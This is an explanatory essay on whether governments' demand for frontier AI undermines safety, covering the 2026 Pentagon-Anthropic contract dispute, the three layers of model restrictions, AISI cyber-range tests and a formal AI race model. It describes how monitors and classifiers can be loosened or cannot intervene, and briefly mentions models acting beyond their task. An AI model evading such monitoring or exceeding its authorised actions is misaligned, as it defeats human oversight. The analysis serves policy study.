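# Do governments want unrestricted, more capable AI models despite their public caution about safety?

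## The question, and how AI models are restricted

Governments warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), test it and in some places regulate it. They also buy it, especially for their armed forces and intelligence services. In 2026 these two roles came into open conflict in a dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic over the conditions Anthropic set for the use of its models. The question is whether governments' demand for AI weakens the precautions they say they want.

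The US government has both warned about powerful AI and pushed to adopt it quickly. In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) warned that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a strategy memorandum that set his department a target of putting the latest models into service within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). (The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

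These positions do not flatly contradict each other, because a government can fear a capability in other hands while wanting it for itself. The White House's Action Plan treats dangers in American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. It also urges the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and asks that the AI they adopt be secure and reliable. These aims conflict when precautions would slow adoption, and Hegseth's memo leaves little doubt that he would then choose speed.

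### Three layers of limits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Today these are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They answer questions, write software and, with access to other programs, carry out tasks on their own. A model can lose its frontier status within months, which is why Hegseth set a deadline in days. Private companies build these models, and each restricts its own. These restrictions, the developer's limits, come in three layers that work quite differently.

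**Training.** A developer first trains a language model on a vast body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well what comes next. At that stage, the model will continue a request for a nerve agent recipe as readily as a request for any other recipe. The developer then trains it further. People, or other models that apply written rules, rank alternative answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. For some requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. Because the tendency to refuse lies in the weights, customers have no list of forbidden topics to edit. The tendency is also imprecise, so a trained model will sometimes refuse a legitimate researcher and sometimes help a malicious user who words a request cleverly.

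A **classifier** is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. Developers train it on labelled examples to estimate how likely it is that a text belongs to a prohibited category, such as instructions for a biological weapon. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the system can record the exchange, alert staff or stop the answer. Because the classifier is outside the main model, a developer can loosen it or leave it out for one customer without retraining anything.

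A **usage policy** is a contract in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. It does not require any change to the software. A developer that learns of a breach can close the account or go to court.

The three layers vary by customer, as shown by undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. Anthropic uses all three on the commercial version of Claude. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, both beyond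 what ordinary customers may do. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

A dispute over a usage policy is about what the customer promises to do with the model. Removing a clause from the contract doesn't change the model's weights, so a model trained to refuse a task will still refuse it. A developer can also remove refusals from a government version while the contract still forbids the use. The claim that a government wants "safety removed" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which restriction they mean, such as the contract terms or the trained refusals.

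### Which parts of the state

"The government" in this debate is several bodies with different jobs, and they want different things from a model.

Armed forces are the largest prospective users. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give its 3 million personnel access to commercial models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Intelligence work includes sifting intercepted messages and finding weaknesses in foreign computer systems, and requests for help with these tasks can look much like a criminal's.

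Testing institutes measure what models can do and how they fail, and have no missions of this kind. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration set up this testing to mirror institutes in the United Kingdom and the European Union. Regulators can impose duties on companies. They include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the United States, which polices unfair business practices, and the European Commission's AI Office in the EU.

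These bodies are less separate than the list suggests. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars reading these provisions as authorising a compulsory licence. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, so it has obvious uses for the models whose dangers it judges.

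The "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, similarly mixes government users of AI with regulators. It has 120 days to report on AI risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Director of National Intelligence chairs it, and the vice chairs include the head of the FTC and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. We can't tell from the membership list alone whether this arrangement will bring the users' knowledge into the regulators' deliberations or give the users a say over the rules.

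### From bans to contracts

AI developers did not always want military work. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone footage. After thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. OpenAI listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses in its usage policy.

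Most of these barriers fell within about thirteen months:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI deletes the words "military and warfare" from its policy, but keeps a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people |
| June 2024 | Anthropic writes exceptions into its usage policy for selected government agencies, among them one for foreign intelligence analysis |
| November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models, whose licence had barred military use, to US national security agencies; Anthropic offers Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud |
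| December 2024 | OpenAI announces a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance |

By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon was dealing directly with the leading AI companies. In *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, Albon (2025) reported that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would help the Pentagon build AI into key national security missions. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million.

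The companies may have had reasons other than government pressure to loosen their restrictions, so this sequence of events does not prove that governments broke their resistance. Defence contracts bring revenue and prestige, and Google's leaders justified their change of policy by arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Some of the bans were also broader than their purpose required. For example, a rule against all "military" use would keep an army hospital from using AI to summarise its paperwork. In 2018 the companies were deciding whether to serve the military at all, but by late 2025 they were negotiating the conditions.

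### The state demand argument

The state demand argument is the claim that governments' demand for powerful AI creates pressure to weaken or bypass safety constraints. People usually make it in a sentence or two, but it rests on five premises.

1. **States gain from capability.** A stronger model finds more flaws in an enemy's software and reads more intelligence in a day. If rivals have such models too, falling behind carries a cost of its own. The White House put the aim bluntly in the Action Plan: "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world".

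2. **Developer's limits hinder state work.** Developers train models to refuse requests about weapons, break-ins and covert surveillance. Soldiers and spies have lawful reasons to make such requests, and a model cannot easily tell who is asking.

3. **States therefore want the limits lifted for themselves.** Hegseth's memo is direct evidence here. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause, a term that permits whatever the law permits, into every contract for AI services.

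4. **States have the means to get this.** They are large customers, they write the law, and they can shut a company out of public business. In 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and the courts have divided over it: Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes a loss for the government in California and a win in Washington.

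5. **What is lifted for the state weakens safety more widely.** Thieves might steal a government version with fewer refusals. A developer might relax its public models to avoid maintaining two sets of rules, or a company that held out might lose ground to one that did not. Haste can also do damage inside the state. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay by two scholars at the US National Defense University, warn that competitive pressure can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation.

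Some of the premises are better supported than others. States plainly seek capability, and the Pentagon has said in writing that it wants fewer contractual limits. How much those limits hinder actual work is an empirical question, and so is whether the fifth premise is true. The wider conclusion depends on that premise. Without it, the argument still describes a state acquiring a less restricted tool, which may be alarming enough for the people the state uses it on, but it gives no reason to think that the models the public uses have become less safe.

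The third premise is also narrower than people who cite it tend to assume. Hegseth's demand concerns usage policies. In the same passage he rejects models with ideological "tuning", which does concern training, but his stated complaint is that such tuning interferes with truthful answers. He never asks in the memo for a model that is harder to control. However, he lists testing and certification among the areas in which his staff must remove "blockers", and he sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into statute. These measures could weaken safety even if no developer changed its policy.

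### The counterargument

States need AI that works and stays under control, so they have their own reasons to keep it safe. When a model produces false information or takes an action nobody ordered, the failure directly harms an officer who relies on it for targeting or logistics, but not an enemy who can trick it. On this view, the armed forces should be among the AI industry's most demanding customers for safety.

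American policy documents offer considerable support for this. The White House observed in the Action Plan that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It proposed a research programme on the problem under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considered the emphasis on secure and reliable military systems one of the plan's particular strengths. The White House also requires reliability and controllability in its directive on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). Annett and Giordano, whose worry about haste supports the other side, also note that forces that build AI into their operations come to depend on the soundness of its data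 and models.

A department may not yet act on a need it has. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and a department in a hurry may field a system before learning its faults.

Governments and AI developers can also disagree about who should control a model. Suppose a model declines to draft a plan for tracking a group of citizens. The developer may see a working safeguard, while the officer who gave the instruction sees a system that failed to perform as required. Both judgments rest on ordinary notions of safety and reliability. A government can therefore sincerely want controllable AI and also want the developer's limits removed, because it sees those limits as giving a company part of the control.

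The two arguments are thus less opposed than they appear. Some precautions serve everyone. For example, training that keeps a model from breaking into systems outside its task is as useful to a general as to a hospital. Other precautions, such as a ban on domestic surveillance, protect people other than the customer, and a government that needs reliable tools has no reason on that account to keep them. The counterargument, if it holds, therefore applies mainly to precautions that serve the state as a user.

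### What a government's "interest" can mean

Whether governments "want" unrestricted AI depends on what counts as evidence that they do, and people on both sides switch between three senses of a government's interest.

*Stated interest* is what officials say, including warnings, speeches and voluntary pledges such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Under that accord, six companies agreed to controls that include preventing their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such statements are easy to find and easy to make. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), treats the assurances about constitutional rights in NSPM-11 as lip service. That judgement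 about motives needs support from what agencies go on to do.

*Revealed interest* is the interest a government shows through its budgets and contracts. The term is adapted from economics, which treats a buyer's choices as better evidence of preference than the buyer's words. By this measure, demand is strong. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, records agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. But contracts are imperfect evidence too. Many are secret, and The Intercept, a US news site, had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). A contract also shows what an agency bought more clearly than why. If the Pentagon pays for a model and spends nothing on a classifier, it may be indifferent to the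 risk, or it may assume that the developer has dealt with it. Spending on test ranges and evaluation counts as revealed interest just as much as spending on models.

*Long-run interest* is what would actually serve the country. It can't be settled from documents, because it requires a judgement about consequences that the officials involved may get wrong. An agency's advantage can differ from the country's, since the country includes the people the agency might watch and the companies whose systems someone might attack with a stolen model. Two rival states may also each do better by fielding models faster, whatever the other does, yet both may end up with less reliable weapons than if they had gone slowly. An official who presses for speed is then doing the job well by every measure the agency keeps, even though the outcome may be worse for the country.

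## What "unrestricted" can mean

In January 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for "unrestricted use" of its models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Taken literally, the two phrases conflict, because a customer who must obey the law is under a restriction. People in this debate use "unrestricted" for at least five different things:

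1. **No usage limits beyond the law.** The contract lets the customer use the model for anything legal.
2. **Fewer refusals.** The developer trains the model to carry out requests that the public version declines.
3. **No live monitoring or blocking.** Neither a classifier nor the developer's staff watches the exchanges or stops an answer.
4. **No power of the developer to change or withdraw the model.** Once the customer has it, the developer cannot alter its behaviour, switch it off or take it back.
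5. **No limits at all.** The customer uses the model for whatever it likes, including things the law forbids.

A developer can grant any of the first four without the others, but it cannot grant the fifth because it cannot waive a statute.

### The January 2026 memo

In his strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth made the clearest official request for contracts with no usage limits beyond the law. The Department of War published the passage under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". To counter ideological "tuning", Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a primary criterion for choosing what to buy. In response to usage policies, he ordered the "any lawful use" clause, with a deadline of 8 July 2026.

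Hegseth objected to limits on military work, but his clause covers any lawful use, in any contract through which the department buys AI services. The department also vets employees, runs hospitals and houses several intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the clause covers an intelligence analyst who works with data about Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, in its talks with Anthropic, the department wanted the same permission for its contractors and subcontractors.

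Hegseth did not define "lawful" in the memo or say who would settle doubtful cases. The department's own lawyers would normally be the first to judge them.

Other officials have mostly asked for the same thing in stronger terms. When Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would cut Anthropic off, he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" (his capitals). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that the military needs "full access" to the models if they are part of its sensitive systems. The phrase is vague, but he was defending the same contractual demand. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) also treated the dispute as contractual. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints passages in which the majority concluded that the department excluded Anthropic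 for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

None of these officials is on record asking for permission to break the law, although some critics interpret "unrestricted" that way.

### Claude Gov and the other senses

The meanings of "unrestricted" can differ widely, as Claude Gov shows. The Pentagon objected to the model's restrictions, even though by early 2026 Anthropic had already given up most of its practical power over what the department did with it.

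An "unrestricted" model can mean one that refuses fewer requests, but officials seldom ask for this directly. Hegseth came close in January, when the press quoted him as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". However, he could have meant limits set by a contract as well as refusals by the model. The one concrete complaint about refusals in the court record came from a health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 it was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this, and the California court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Defence users already had a tailored model, Claude Gov. The same court's March ruling, reproduced as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, records that Claude Gov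 has different safeguards from the civilian models and can, for example, analyse documents marked "Top Secret". The government had got a more compliant model through ordinary customer service, with no "any lawful use" clause in force.

The clause may still eventually affect how models are trained. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, from a law firm, tells defence contractors to prepare for the government to expect models to allow "any lawful use", and suggests that some may need separate products for the government and other customers. The 2018 procurement law that Hegseth relied on covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product. In September, the D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote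 that the department reasonably feared a design that would block functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On that reasoning, a customer with a contractual right to every lawful use can treat a trained refusal as interference with the product. A demand about contracts then becomes a demand about training, even if nobody states it. The ruling may not last. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

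The Pentagon had little left to ask for on live monitoring and blocking. Claude Gov's monitoring program cannot stop an answer, and Anthropic sees neither the risk scores nor the prompts, so only someone on the government's side could act on a high score. The closest thing to a complaint came from Emil Michael, the under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. This arrangement would have applied only to uses that the contract already forbade, and Claude would have kept working if an officer had not called, though an officer could reasonably find the requirement intolerable in the middle of an operation. The California court found no evidence that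 Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

The Pentagon was more worried that Anthropic could change or withdraw the model. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can do neither. A deployed model is a fixed set of weights on someone else's computers, and the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model and deliver it as a complete replacement. Before approving the replacement, cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

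Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Government lawyers argued instead that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", whatever the contract said. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument. The majority wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", so it will always need the next version, which Anthropic will have trained.

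That point would be hard to dismiss as a pretext, because it follows from Hegseth's own 30-day deadline for new models. A department that keeps to the deadline depends on the developer's next round of training, so no single company can sell it a model that both stays at the frontier and will never be changed by an outsider.

That left the two contractual prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had not treated them as a danger before the dispute. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the prohibitions were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

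### One request: profiles from purchased location data

Many phone apps record a phone's location and pass it on, usually with an advertising ID in place of a name. Data brokers collect and sell these records. The records can still identify people, because the combination of where a phone is at night and where it is during working hours usually matches only one person.

Suppose an analyst at a Pentagon intelligence agency has bought location records for half a million phones in an American city. The analyst asks a model to work out each owner's name, home and workplace, and to list the places of worship, clinics and political meetings they visit.

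US law restricts government purchases of personal data less than most people would expect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The Court called its decision narrow and said it did not consider collection for national security. The case concerned records the government had demanded, and agencies have since argued that it does not apply to records they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data for intelligence purposes. The Stored Communications Act limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers that got their data from apps. In April 2024 the House of Representatives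 passed a bill to close this gap, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Some legal limits remain. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as worship and protest, with exceptions that include one for law enforcement. The Pentagon's intelligence rules require an authorised purpose, such as finding foreign spies, and forbid collecting information on Americans solely to monitor activity protected by the First Amendment. The same rules treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available. An agency that set out to compile a register of churchgoers would be in legal trouble, but it would have a much better case if it built the same profiles while looking for foreign agents, so much would depend on how its lawyers described the purpose.

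Assume that the lawyers approve. What happens next depends on which restrictions the developer has lifted.

With **no usage limits beyond the law**, the analyst breaks no promise to the developer. The agency would have breached the policy that applied to Claude Gov in January 2026, because the request looks very much like mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic would not have known, but the prohibition could still have mattered if a lawyer or reluctant official inside the agency had pointed to it. Even with the prohibition lifted, the model may decline the request.

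**Fewer refusals** would remove that obstacle. A model trained to assist with intelligence work would match the addresses and write the profiles, even if the contract still forbade doing so.

The lack of **live monitoring or blocking** matters more in this example than it would for, say, a request for a weapon design, because a single prompt about one phone could come from a legitimate investigation. Only someone who sees the prompts together can tell that the analyst is profiling a city. Without monitoring, the developer can't see the pattern, and the agency's inspectors may not see it either unless the agency keeps its own logs.

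Suppose a newspaper reveals the project and the developer wants to stop it. If the developer has **no power to change or withdraw the model**, the copy on the agency's computers keeps producing profiles. The developer can end the contract or train its next model to refuse, but the agency can keep using the old one until it needs something better.

With **no limits at all**, the agency would not need the brokers. It could take location records from phone companies without a warrant, add the contents of private messages, and keep the register of churchgoers. The law forbids these steps, and an "any lawful use" clause would not change that.

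### Whether the law is limit enough

Defenders of the clause argue that it does not demand unrestricted AI, because the law heavily restricts the armed forces whatever software they use. They also argue that voters choose the people who write the law and command the military, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complained of the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded part of this in February when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

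The argument is strong but incomplete. If surveillance law has a gap, Congress is the proper body to close it, and varying company policies are a poor substitute. Companies can also drop their policies whenever business requires it.

But the law can lag behind what the technology makes possible. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In the case of the location data, Congress never had to decide how many Americans an agency may profile from purchased records, because the labour involved kept the number small. A team of analysts might have managed a few hundred profiles in a month. A model removes most of that labour, so an agency can lawfully do on a very large scale what was tolerable on a small one, without anybody having voted for it.

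The executive branch also writes many of the rules that decide what is lawful for its own staff. It cannot repeal the Constitution or a statute, but it can revise executive orders, the Pentagon's intelligence rules and departmental directives, including the one on autonomous weapons. In the January memo, Hegseth told his AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy, and the board he created can waive requirements that are not in statute. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets the clause as holding AI only to the general legal standard for force, rather than a higher one of "meaningful human control". Hegseth did not expressly withdraw the department's preference for such control, so commanders have to guess how much of it still applies. By contrast, the department needs the other party's consent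 to change a prohibition in a contract.

A use can also be legal even if the model is not yet fit for it. Anthropic's main argument against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet do it reliably. It also warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

The negotiators seem to have understood how much could depend on the word "lawful". By 4 March they disagreed over only a few words on the bulk collection of data, according to an email from Michael reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. Michael wanted the contract to allow collection "in accordance with" the law, while the draft allowed it "only as permitted under" the law. The natural reading is that the first wording allows whatever no law forbids, while the second requires a law that gives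 permission. The two would have much the same effect for most military work, but they could lead to opposite results for location data bought from a broker, because Congress has neither clearly forbidden nor clearly authorised that practice.

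## Why states want the most capable models

The state demand argument assumes that states gain from capable AI and lose by having less of it than their rivals. Rivalry has shaped American policy on military AI from the beginning. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a US Navy lieutenant's study of how the armed services buy AI, dates that policy from Washington's response to a development plan China issued in 2017. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, warned that the country "was not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 memo that "this transformation is a race", and the White House's June directive, NSPM-11, orders that the newest models be supplied "without delay".

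### The security dilemma

Governments can end up in such a race even if none of them plans an attack. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this the "security dilemma". When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure that the arms are only for defence, so they arm too, and the first state then faces better-armed neighbours. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons look like defensive ones.

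AI for cyber operations clearly has the second of these features. A model finds a software flaw the same way whether its user wants to repair it or exploit it. A foreign government that learns that a state has bought such a model cannot tell which use the buyer intends, and the buyer may well intend both. It is less clear that attack is easier than defence, because defenders can run the same models on their own systems and fix what they find. But fixing flaws takes money and attention, and many organisations have devoted too little of either to it for years.

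On 3 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defence against hackers, told the country to expect an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the state best placed to carry out such operations. China has repeatedly denied such accusations. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which conducts cyber operations of its own, so a Chinese official could give a similar warning about Britain.

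### What current models can do in a cyberattack

These fears depend on what the models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British science ministry, has tested their hacking skills since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

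A real attack chains dozens of steps, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must take over from an initial foothold. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, according to AISI, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed an attack on an industrial control system, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Both networks lacked active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

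AISI's next range addressed part of that objection. "Zero Energy" imitates a research company with hardened systems, and its builders planted no route through it, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and AISI gave them no method. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's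 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was still easier than a real operation. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defender to respond to an intrusion. A misconfigured router let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended, and AISI had turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

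The price would matter to a state because skilled hackers are scarce and an agency could run hundreds of such attempts at once. The size of the improvement would matter too, since on this range an agency would have failed with the older model and succeeded every time with the newer one. One range with one narrow goal cannot establish that capability usually improves this abruptly, but the result helps explain why an intelligence service would hate to be a version behind. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results reflect capabilities that ordinary customers cannot buy.

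OpenAI describes the same prospect in its own safety rules. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI wrote this definition as a warning, but an official at a signals intelligence agency could use it to describe the model the agency wants.

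The most capable models are also improving quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

Leads are correspondingly short. In a comparison on cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this finding can't be used to predict whether such open models will match the later jump in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh nevertheless expects open models comparable to Astra during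 2027. A government could see a lead of about half a year as a reason to hurry, or conclude that being first brings little advantage.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a contest of this kind can affect safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

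A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that one leads by Δ. The leader wants *s* as high as possible, because *s* is its chance of success once it has won. But every increase in *s* lowers its score and makes it easier for the rival to overtake by taking fewer precautions. The rival compares two outcomes:

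- To overtake, it must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

The rival overtakes if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore goes up to that level and no further, unless it reaches complete safety first:

*s* = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

Armstrong and colleagues give this result with a one-sentence reason, and the steps above fill in the algebra.

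If the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity (how much the teams mind losing to each other) is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. With enmity at 0.2, it chooses complete safety. The lead is the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from enmity. In this model, wanting the best AI makes a team reckless only when its lead is small compared with the enmity.

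More competitors usually make disaster more likely, and so, surprisingly, does knowledge of each other's capabilities. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody does. This is an awkward result for institutes such as AISI, which publish comparisons between countries' models. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold to a slower pace. Publishing test results may therefore be harmful when rivals are simply racing but helpful when they are trying to restrain each other.

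Armstrong and colleagues were describing teams of developers, but most governments buy their AI. Their result applies to a government only when that government influences how careful its suppliers are or makes a similar choice itself, such as how long to test a model before deploying it.

### How much safety costs

The model assumes that each unit of safety costs a full unit of performance. Suppose instead that it costs *k* units, so that a team's score is *c − ks*. This is an extension and does not appear in the paper. To overtake, the rival must now set its safety just below *s* − Δ/*k*, and the same comparison as before gives:

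*s* = the smaller of 1 and Δ/(*ke*)

With the lead still at 0.2, the leader's safety comes out as follows:

| Enmity *e* | *k* = 2 (safety is expensive) | *k* = 1 (the original model) | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.2 (safety is cheap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
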